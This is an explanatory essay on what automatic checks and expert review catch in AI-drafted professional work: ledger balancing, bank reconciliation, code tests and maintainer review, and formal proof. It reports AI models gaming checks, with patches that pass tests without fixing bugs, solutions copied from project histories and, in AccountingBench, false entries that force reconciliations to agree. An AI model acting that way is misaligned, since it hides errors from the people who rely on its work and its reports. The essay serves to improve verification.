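# Checking AI in professional work: what automatic checks can catch and what needs expert review

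## What a check is and what makes one easy to build

AI systems now draft much of the work that accountants, lawyers, programmers and analysts used to draft themselves, including ledger entries, court filings, software and financial models. The drafts contain errors, and a person or software has to find them before anyone relies on the result. A guardrail is any check on an AI system's output before it is used. How much effort a guardrail takes and how reliably it works depend largely on the kind of error. Some guardrails take almost no effort and rarely fail, while others take a qualified person most of an afternoon and still let errors through.

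A company pays a contractor $48,000 for work on its warehouse roof, and an AI system records the payment. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as a debit to one account and a credit to another, and the two amounts must match. If the system enters a debit of $48,000 to repairs and a credit of $84,000 to cash, any accounting package rejects the entry. If both amounts are $48,000, the package accepts it. But the contractor replaced the whole roof, and a new roof that will last twenty years is normally an asset, whose cost the company spreads over those years at $2,400 a year. Recording the full cost as a repair makes this year's profit about $45,600 too low. The package can't detect this error by comparing the two amounts. Somebody has to read the contractor's invoice and decide whether the roof counts as an asset under the company's policy.

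Court filings go wrong in the same two ways. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes one filing that cited a nonexistent 1974 case, Graham v. Nyquist, and another that cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a point the decision does not contain.

### Misses and false alarms

A check compares a piece of work against a specification, which is a written standard, and returns pass or fail. For the balancing rule, the specification is one line: total debits equal total credits. For the roof, it is the company's policy on assets and the accounting standards behind it, parts of which are open to argument.

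A miss is an error that the check lets through. A false alarm is correct work that the check flags as wrong. Recall is the share of the real errors that the check finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Here are invented figures for a check on 1,000 ledger entries, 50 of them wrong:

| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
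| Correct entries | 20 (false alarms) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Both numbers are needed to judge a check, because a useless check that flags every entry has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

Precision also depends on how good the work was to begin with. Suppose a better AI system gets only 5 entries in 1,000 wrong, and the check is unchanged. The check now catches 4 errors and raises about 21 false alarms. Precision has dropped to 16%, so a person who follows up the flags will find nothing wrong about five times out of six.

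A checker that catches most errors can also raise many false alarms. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and a set of legal excerpts, it found 84.4% of the faulty citations (its recall), but its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, precision was about 41%, so more than half of the flags were false alarms.

### Four conditions

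A check is easy to build when there is a written standard, the machine can access the evidence, there is one right answer or a way to recognise any right answer, and running the check takes much less effort than doing the work. The balancing rule meets all four conditions.

The roof entry is hard to check without a written standard that covers it. Matt Paparella and Matthew Worley, of the accounting firm Crowe, describe the same problem more generally in Bloomberg Government's *What Software's AI Shift Reveals About the Future of Tax Work* (2026). Tax departments build AI tools that classify thousands of ledger entries quickly, but the results are inconsistent wherever nobody has defined the policy on assets, the exceptions, or the threshold above which an amount counts as material. When two entries are inconsistent, no check can determine which is wrong without a standard to compare them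 with.

A check can also fail good work by testing for a requirement the task never stated. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing AI systems, gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical computing tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, a correct script saved anywhere else fails. The guide's rule of thumb is that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a task, which is a sensible test for any specification and easy to try.

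A clear standard does not help when the software cannot access the relevant facts. Lawyers cite the exact page that supports a point, and the standard is clear because the passage is either on that page or not. Yet the GPT-5 checker caught only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the failures to missing page numbers in the sources available to it, and note that commercial legal databases require a subscription. In the roof example, the missing evidence might be an invoice in somebody's email.

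Checks that accept only one expected answer fail good answers that nobody expected. In a simulated airline-booking test, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the booking policy and, according to Anthropic, a better solution for the customer than the test allowed for. The test scored this as a failure. Building a check that accepts any right answer is possible in some fields but takes care. The research group Epoch AI keeps a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, each with its own checking program. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that two problems were removed in July 2026 because their programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Building such a check is harder still in tax, where, as Paparella and Worley point out, a question often has no single objectively correct outcome.

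Whether anybody runs a check depends on how much effort it takes. In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of checking with the effort of doing. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. People can make checking easier by preparing in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition maths problem, and good test cases let a programmer check a solution without reading it. This preparation takes work, which is worthwhile when the same check runs many times, but much professional work, such as the argument of a particular brief, comes up only once.

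Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that chat, images and short bursts of code were the first AI products to catch on because a person can check them in seconds. A long legal filing takes a lawyer much longer to check. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer who has no measurements of where a tool tends to fail must either check everything or accept a significant risk. Having a second AI system do the checking reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it. The GPT-5 citation checker averaged 15.3 steps for each short excerpt.

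### Software, models and people as checkers

The same three kinds of check appear across the professions. A fixed-rule check is ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same input. A model judge is an AI model that assesses whether work meets a stated criterion. In expert review, a qualified person examines the work and can accept, correct or reject it.

Anthropic compares the same three kinds of check under slightly different names. Fixed rules are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid work that does not match the expected pattern. Model judges can handle free-form answers, but their verdicts can change from one run to the next, and they need calibrating against human graders. Human experts are the "gold standard", but they are slow and expensive.

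That ranking needs some qualification. Of the three, only an expert can exercise professional judgement with any authority, which means making a choice that the written rules leave open and defending it. Experts are much worse at catching slips. Paparella and Worley describe tax workpapers in which a negative $1 million has become a positive $1 million, and five or six reviewers, all acting in good faith, miss the error. A fixed rule that compares the figure with the ledger would catch it at once.

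### The test-oracle problem

Software testers had trouble judging output long before AI systems wrote code. They call a way of determining the right output for a given input an oracle. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* pointed out that many programs have no oracle, or have one that takes too much work to be practical. One reason is that people write programs to get answers they don't have, such as next year's pension liability, so they have no known answer to compare with the output.

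Weyuker's remedies are still the usual ones. A tester can write a second program independently from the same specification and compare the outputs, or run simple cases with known answers and hope that the hard cases behave likewise. Often a tester can also tell that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. Clerks who added long columns by hand did this by casting out nines. They added up the digits of each number until a single digit remained, added those results together and reduced again, then did the same to the total. If the two digits differed, the total was wrong, though the clerk still did not know the right one. A total could pass this check and still be wrong. The method never catches swapped digits, for example, because 48,000 and 84,000 have the same digit sum.

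The balancing rule for ledgers is a partial oracle too. It can prove an entry wrong and can never prove one right.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that every software system has a single true oracle, even one out of reach, because software engineering is partly a social process and engineers may have different expectations. Accountants can disagree in the same way about how to treat a roof. The paper's definitions require agreement only on whether a given test should have passed on a given version of the program.

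### Why AI improves fastest where checking is easy

Ease of checking also affects how good an AI system's work is before anyone checks it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic score rewards the better attempts, and training makes those more likely. An automatic check can supply the score. Hence what Wei calls verifier's law: the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that matter:

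- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict tracks real quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post, that hand-written software automated work people could specify, such as typing and bookkeeping in the 1980s, while AI automates work people can verify. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Progress is fast where these conditions hold, as in maths and code, and slower on tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

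Wei's evidence for the law is thin. Wei mostly points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that those benchmarks were easy to verify. But benchmark designers pick tasks they can mark, as Wei more or less says, so the pattern would appear even if the law were false. Later results in mathematics are better evidence. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the Paul Erdős problems that AI has solved include three that were each famous in their field and the subject of numerous papers.

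Wei's list overlaps heavily with the four conditions for an easy check. Its ranking criterion matters mainly for training. The more interesting difference is that the list does not require the evidence to be readily available. An accountant has to find the invoice, whereas a benchmark designer can supply whatever the checker needs in advance.

If Wei and Karpathy are right, the errors left in AI work will increasingly be those that no simple check can catch. In bookkeeping, for example, AI will still misclassify roof costs after it has mostly stopped producing unbalanced entries.

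Better checking also does not remove the work of specifying what is wanted. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort on a novel task that no machine can check as roughly (ν + c)E, where E is the size of the task, ν is the novel share that a person must specify and c is the effort of reviewing the output. Automatic checking reduces c but not ν. The paper's reason is that being able to tell right outputs from wrong ones does not help in working out what the right one would be. This is too strong as a general claim, because guess-and-check search uses that ability to find correct outputs. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve system as a clever version of this search, suited to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. But a person still had to choose that problem and state it precisely.

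### Agreement with the specification

Mathematics has the strictest checks of any field. In the programming language Lean, software can verify a proof step by step. For the Erdős problems in their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom accept a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, uses only permitted axioms, and passes a recheck from scratch by Lean's core program. An accepted submission is therefore a valid proof of the conjecture as stated in Lean. But 17 of the problems had no suitable Lean statement, so software translated them. Bloom, a mathematician who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, then read every translation to confirm that it matched the original. Lean could not check this because the originals are in English and their meaning depends on what Erdős had in mind.

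In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Human mathematicians graded 200 of the resulting solutions as definitely right or wrong and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had meant to pose. The other 50 solved a misread version of the problem, usually because a technical term had more than one accepted definition and sometimes because of a copying error. In one case, the mistake was in Erdős's own paper and the site had copied it faithfully. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification cannot help with any of these errors.

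Fifty out of 63 is probably a worse ratio than ordinary work would produce. Garbled problems are often easy, so a system that tries 700 problems will tend to solve the garbled ones first. The same thing can happen wherever an AI system searches for work that passes a check, since exploiting a loophole in the specification is often the easiest way to pass.

Vague wording causes similar problems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system proved one version of a loosely worded problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős intended that version. Another round of work, including a new formal proof, followed two days later.

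A badly written policy would do the same for the warehouse roof. If the policy classifies any bill from a roofing contractor as a repair, a fixed-rule check will pass the $48,000 entry and the next new roof as well.

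## Compilers, type checkers and tests for code

Programmers have more automatic checks than people in most professions, and they usually run the quickest ones first. Before anyone runs the code, software checks that its syntax is valid, that its parts are compatible and that it contains no known bad patterns.

Suppose an accountant asks an AI system for a function that gives the yearly charge for an asset. The request says to spread the cost evenly over the asset's life, so the $48,000 warehouse roof costs $2,400 a year in years 1 to 20 and nothing after that. The system writes this in the programming language Python:

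```python
def yearly_charge(cost: float, life: int, year: int) -> float:
    if year < 1:
        return 0.0
    return cost / life
```

The function returns zero for any year before the purchase and otherwise returns the cost divided by the useful life. It has a bug but can still pass every check described next.

### From parsing to regression tests

A parser checks a program's text against the grammar of the programming language, so it rejects code with a missing bracket or colon. It would accept `cost * life` because the expression is grammatical, even though it wrongly puts the roof's first-year charge at $960,000.

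A type checker compares the kind of value each part of a program expects with the kind it gets. The first line of the function declares `cost` as a number that may have decimals, and `life` and `year` as whole numbers. If another part of the program supplies text instead of a number, the type checker rejects it before the program runs. But it accepts `yearly_charge(48000, 1, 20)`, which swaps the life and the year, because both are whole numbers. The result is a charge of $48,000. A programmer can prevent the swap by declaring separate types for the two values, but this adds work wherever the program uses them.

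A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run. In languages such as Java and Rust, it also checks types, and it rejects code that breaks the grammar or the type rules. Python programmers need a separate type checker, which many of them don't use.

A linter searches code for patterns that tend to cause trouble, such as an unused variable or a line that can never run. It also enforces a project's style rules. Here the linter has nothing to flag, because the two lines about years before the purchase use `year`. If the AI system had left those lines out, `year` would be unused and a linter could flag it. A programmer who looked into the warning would probably find the real bug too.

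Unit tests run a small piece of the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Here are three tests for the roof, along with a fourth that nobody wrote:

| Year | Expected charge | Function returns | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | tested, passes |
| 1 | $2,400 | $2,400 | tested, passes |
| 20 | $2,400 | $2,400 | tested, passes |
| 21 | $0 | $2,400 | not tested |

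The function never stops charging, so after 25 years the company would have recorded $60,000 of cost for a $48,000 roof. Programmers often measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Coverage here is 100%, because the three tests run every line. The bug is a missing condition, which a coverage tool can't detect because it measures only the code that was written.

After each change, programmers rerun a project's existing tests, called regression tests, to find out whether something that used to work has broken. These tests can't detect damage to behaviour that never had a test. They also preserve old mistakes. If someone had recorded $2,400 as the expected charge for year 21, the corrected function would fail the test.

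### Gaps in the tests

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Wu, Feng and colleagues call a patch (a proposed change to existing code) plausible if it passes its tests. A plausible patch may still be incorrect. Even a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code may cover only one example of what the repair should do.

Researchers have measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives the report and the code and writes a patch without seeing the tests. Software then runs tests that should fail before the repair and pass after it, plus regression tests that should pass both times (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The patch has to pass them all.

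In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half of these problems. They had an AI model write tests for lines of code that the old tests never ran. They then had it write incorrect patches that still passed all the tests, and added tests to reject those. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

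One of the problems required changing how Django, a web framework, sends a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed even though they fail when the password is stored as a number. A type checker could have caught this, but only if the surrounding code declared that a password might be a number.

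The one-in-five figure is an estimate. Yu and colleagues used a vote of three AI models to decide whether a differently written patch was equivalent to the human one. They loosened tests that rejected equivalent patches, but some of the 2,184 patches may still be correct.

The number of attempts also matters. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with older repair programs, which generated patches until one passed the tests. Wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching more widely could reduce the number of correct repairs, because the program stopped at the first patch that passed. The ratios will differ for AI models, but anyone who lets a model retry until the tests pass is running the same kind of search.

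Tests that AI agents write often check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), Banik found that 80.2% of agents' changes to test files contained only weak checks or no explicit ones.

### What maintainers reject

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge (add to the project). In a March 2026 study, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems as they would review any other patch. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. Together they reviewed 296 pull requests (patches submitted for merging), covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

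The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written a patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. The main analysis used only patches that had passed the automated tests, and METR counted every patch that failed them as one a maintainer would refuse.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 34.9 points below it before the adjustment. Even on the adjusted figures, the maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the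 tests.

The maintainers could choose between three reasons for a rejection:

- the patch does not solve the reported problem, or has bugs;
- it breaks other code;
- the code is poor, for example because it is verbose or ignores the project's standards.

When a patch passes the tests but fails to solve the problem or breaks other code, the tests have missed a fault they were meant to catch. Poor code can also pass, because the tests include no standard for code quality. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) catalogues 87 types of quality issue, ranging well beyond functional bugs, based on developers' own corrections, conversations with AI tools and interviews.

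The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, they rejected many patches only for code quality that would have failed the tests with earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

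The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had already accepted them. Most of the rejections seem to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR applied that lower bar to the AI patches, the maintainers' scores were still roughly half the automated ones, so strictness about details does not explain the gap.

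METR also estimated the length of tasks each model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are less stable than the main result because few of the tasks are very short or very long.

The study has several limits. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The maintainers worked without their usual automated tests and linting, and may have recognised some of the human patches. They were also told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems. There is some evidence that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it mostly disappears when the comparison includes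 only models that were the best available at their release. The study includes no model released after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged none mergeable as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Those four needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. Three had linting, formatting or typing problems, which automatic tools could have caught. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one did not work properly.

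### Newer models

The closest evidence on later models comes from benchmarks that try to grade patches by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The company behind it, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote the criteria for each task, and a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Ordinary software checks whether the project builds and whether the tests and linter pass, while a model judge assesses readability and design. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores are weighted, so they are not directly comparable with METR's acceptance rates.

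In one task, a maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through a single new function, and made this a blocking criterion. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. A user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output passes. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go to the file, and the rest will still go to the screen.

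GPT-6 Astra came within 0.4 points of the leading model, Claude Fable 5, on a revised version of the benchmark, according to Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026). Such scores are useful for ranking models, but they do not measure how much of a model's work a maintainer would accept.

*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark set in a simulated software company. The requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues, who sometimes contradict each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Part of this gap may arise because a single failed test leaves an assignment incomplete. If an assignment has five tests and each passes independently 63% of the time, all five pass only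 about 10% of the time.

Results from everyday use look better for AI systems. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. Developers on GitHub can ask for revisions, which METR's setting did not allow. Some merges may also reflect light review, since code now arrives faster than people can review it. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work, so errors get past tests and reviewers.

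### Tests that reject correct code

Tests also raise false alarms. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or description.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that require a detail missing from the task description. In one task, involving a tool that draws diagrams of code, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`. The description never gives that name, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails before the tests start. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests that check for features beyond those described. In a task from a mathematics library, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check for all three fixes even though the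 description covers only one.

The 59.4% figure is far too high for the benchmark as a whole, because the audit picked problems that a strong model found hard. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full 500, and there may be others among the problems that OpenAI did not audit. METR found a much lower rate when maintainers looked at some patches that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 problems, but the sample was small and not random. If the true rate is higher, the 24-point gap is somewhat too large, because maintainers would have accepted some patches that METR counted as refused. This would not affect the finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches.

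OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later after auditing that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict and others too lax. The engineers were more likely to notice lax tests, naming them as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

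According to OpenAI, the overly strict tests arise because a programmer writes them to confirm one particular patch, and the benchmark then applies them to everybody else's. This does little harm in an ordinary project, where a programmer who sees a correct patch fail can change the test. In a benchmark, nobody may check whether a patch that failed was correct.

Wu and colleagues found that extra tests can expose missed faults but can also reject valid alternatives. For FrontierCode, each task's author has to try to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong patch, then write a correct patch that differs from the expected one. Any team could check its own tests this way.

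### Passing without solving the problem

Models sometimes pass tests without solving the problem, by remembering a published answer from training, finding it online, or writing code that works for little beyond the tested cases. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Graders now watch for this, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a run scores zero if it consults a source containing the solution.

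The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair experiment on the programming language PHP in which the program under repair helped judge its own tests. They recommend recording which tests influenced the choice of a patch and which stayed hidden until that choice was final. A company can apply this by keeping some tests where the AI system cannot read or edit them.

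### Formal proof

Unit tests try a few inputs. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. For the roof function, the specification could be:

> For any positive cost and any life of at least one year, the charge is cost ÷ life in each year from year 1 to the end of the life, and zero in all other years.

No valid proof exists for the function as written, because the statement is false for year 21. Some verification tools would report that year as a counterexample. Once a programmer adds the missing condition, the proof succeeds. Unlike any set of unit tests, the proof covers every asset, including a roof with a life of twenty years and a van with a life of five.

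But the specification itself can be too weak. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A good way to find such gaps is to write deliberately wrong programs and check whether they meet the specification, just as Yu and colleagues used wrong patches to find gaps in tests.

The statement being proved can also leave out part of how the program runs. If the proof assumes exact arithmetic but the company records whole cents, $10,000 spread over three years becomes three charges of $3,333.33, which add up to one cent less than the total.

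The statement may also be precise but not what the company wanted. Suppose the company's written policy starts the charge in the month when an asset comes into use, and the accountant left this out of the request. For a roof finished at the end of September, the right charges are $600 in the first calendar year, $2,400 in each of the next nineteen and $1,800 in the twenty-first. The proven function matches its specification, but it gives $2,400 in the first year and nothing in the twenty-first. Somebody who knows the policy has to read the formal statement, as Bloom read the Lean translations, and notice that it ignores the starting month.

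## Books that balance and accounts that reconcile

Double-entry bookkeeping has given bookkeepers a way to check their arithmetic for more than five hundred years. Debits must equal credits, so accounting software can reject an entry that doesn't balance, whatever the payment was for. Bank reconciliation, another old check, compares a company's record of its cash with the bank's. Both checks work the same way on an AI system's entries as on a clerk's, and several studies have measured the errors they miss.

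### Double entry in numbers

An account is a running total of one kind of thing, such as cash, buildings or money owed to suppliers. A debit goes on the left side of an account and a credit on the right. The arithmetic is easier to follow if debits are positive numbers and credits are negative, as in the plain-text bookkeeping language Beancount. The entries in each transaction then have to add up to zero.

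Suppose the company with the warehouse starts September with $150,000 in the bank, a building worth $400,000 and a $250,000 loan. The remaining $300,000 belongs to the owners, and accountants call it equity. Assets are positive, while loans, unpaid bills and equity are negative. The bill for the new roof arrives, and the company then pays it by cheque:

| Account | Opening balance | Bill arrives | Company pays | Closing balance |
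|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 150,000 | | −48,000 | 102,000 |
| Buildings | 400,000 | +48,000 | | 448,000 |
| Owed to suppliers | 0 | −48,000 | +48,000 | 0 |
| Bank loan | −250,000 | | | −250,000 |
| Equity | −300,000 | | | −300,000 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a trial balance, a list of every account with its balance. It adds up to zero because the opening balances did and the entries in each transaction do too. Moving the negative accounts to the other side gives the accounting equation, assets = liabilities + equity, which here is $550,000 = $250,000 + $300,000.

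An expense reduces equity. If the company had recorded the roof as a repair, assets would be $502,000 and equity $252,000, and the equation would still hold.

The trial balance used to catch more errors than it does now. Clerks copied every amount by hand from one book to another and added up long columns, and a mismatch between total debits and total credits revealed a mistake. Software doesn't make those mistakes, and it usually rejects unbalanced entries. Most of the remaining errors are in what a person or an AI system tells the software to record.

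A bookkeeper can also balance an entry without knowing the right answer. In an example from ACCA's *Suspense accounts and error correction*, a guide for accountancy students, a business pays $32 for repairs but the receipt shows only $23. The bookkeeper debits $23 to repairs and $9 to a suspense account, which temporarily holds amounts that nobody can yet explain. The entry balances, and the $9 stays visible until somebody investigates. An AI system that keeps books needs an account like this and an instruction to use it. Otherwise it may add the $9 to repairs, which also balances, and nobody will know that the $9 was unexplained.

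### Errors that leave the books balanced

Accountancy students learn a standard list of errors that a trial balance cannot reveal. ACCA lists five, and WAEC's *Financial Accounting WASSCE (SC), 2016*, an examiners' report on a West African school exam, adds duplicated entries and errors that offset each other. The table shows these errors in the roof example, simplified here to a single correct entry that debits buildings and credits cash by $48,000.

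| Error | Example | Effect on recorded cash |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody records the payment | $48,000 too high |
| Duplication | Somebody records the payment twice | $48,000 too low |
| Wrong amount on both sides | The debit and the credit are both $84,000 | $36,000 too low |
| Reversed entry | The debit goes to cash and the credit to buildings | $96,000 too high |
| Wrong account | The debit goes to vehicles, another asset | None |
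| Wrong type of account | The debit goes to repairs, an expense | None |
| Offsetting errors | The roof goes in at $49,000, and a $6,000 scaffolding bill at $5,000 | None in total |

The trial balance totals zero in all seven cases.

An experiment from January 2025 gives an idea of how many errors get past the balancing rule. Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages*, asked five small open models to invent a business event that would change a company's ability to pay its short-term debts, and then to record the event in Beancount. Beancount's compiler rejects entries that do not balance, and the researchers also used it to catch entries to accounts missing from the company's balance sheet. They examined 300 samples, including ones where the model never produced a transaction:

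| Result | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No transaction | 120 | 40% |
| Rejected: does not balance | 70 | 23% |
| Rejected: unknown account | 53 | 18% |
| Compiles but is wrong | 32 | 11% |
| Compiles and is correct | 25 | 8% |

Only 19% of the samples compiled. The compiler did fairly well as a check, catching 123 of the 155 bad transactions (79% recall). But the models were so poor that more than half of the samples that compiled were still wrong, often because the entry did not match the event it was supposed to record. These models are far behind current ones, and the study is now mainly useful as an early count of entries that balance but are wrong.

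### Bank reconciliation

A reconciliation compares two independent records of the same thing and explains every difference. For cash, the two records are the company's ledger and the bank's statement. They rarely agree on a given day, even when both are right. If the contractor has not yet paid in the cheque for the roof, the money has left the ledger but not the bank. The bank may also have taken a $115 charge that nobody at the company has recorded:

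| | Ledger | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on 30 September | $102,000 | $149,885 |
| Roof cheque not yet paid in | | −$48,000 |
| Bank charge missing from the ledger | −$115 | |
| Adjusted balance | $101,885 | $101,885 |

The cheque needs no correction because it will appear in the bank's records within days. The charge is missing from the books, so the bookkeeper records it by debiting bank charges and crediting cash.

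The bank statement is a stronger check than the trial balance because somebody else produced it. When a bookkeeper misreads $48,000 as $84,000, the wrong figure goes into both sides of the entry, so the two sides still match. The bank recorded the cheque independently when it paid the money out, so it is unlikely to have made the same mistake.

Reconciliation would expose the first four errors in the table, since each leaves recorded cash wrong. It would expose the offsetting errors only if somebody matches the payments one by one, because the totals agree. It would not expose a debit to vehicles or repairs, because the bank's records show that $48,000 went to a roofing contractor but not what the contractor did.

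A supplier's statement can also confirm what the company owes, and a warehouse count can confirm how much stock it holds. The outside record must be independent of the ledger, and automation can undermine this. If an AI system builds the ledger from the bank's data feed, the reconciliation compares the bank statement with a copy of itself. It will still catch copying mistakes, but it will miss a supplier's bill that the company has received and not yet paid, because the bill appears in neither record.

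### Forced agreement

A reconciliation also stops being useful if the bookkeeper can make the two records agree without finding out why they differ. This happened in AccountingBench, a July 2025 test by the startup Penrose in which AI models did the monthly bookkeeping for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. When the ledger did not match the bank balance, models sometimes used unrelated transactions to make up the difference.

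Suppose recorded cash is $500 too high because nobody entered a bank fee. A model looks for something worth $500, finds an old payment to a supplier and records it a second time. Cash now agrees with the bank, but the fee is still missing and the supplier's account is also wrong by $500. Before the false entry, the reconciliation would have revealed the missing fee, but comparing the balances now reveals neither error.

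Errors of this kind build up. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports Penrose's finding that, after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a qualified accountant's. In later months they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, then struggled to correct the entries.

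A company can make it harder to force accounts to agree. Software can require each ledger payment to match one line on the bank statement by amount, date and payee, so that a duplicate entry is left unmatched. It can also block new entries in months the company has already closed. Probably the most important step is to let the AI system submit a reconciliation with an unexplained difference, because a system that can finish only when the difference is zero may make false entries to remove it.

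Two records can also agree because both contain the same error. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a benchmark that the AI company Mercor built with Ramp, which sells finance software. A law firm pays some costs on behalf of clients and expects to recover them, so it should record those costs as an asset. The task was to reconcile a detailed list of these costs with the firm's main ledger. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of $0.00 in both and concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an expense when they belonged in the asset account. The model had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that governed whether the firm could recover the fees.

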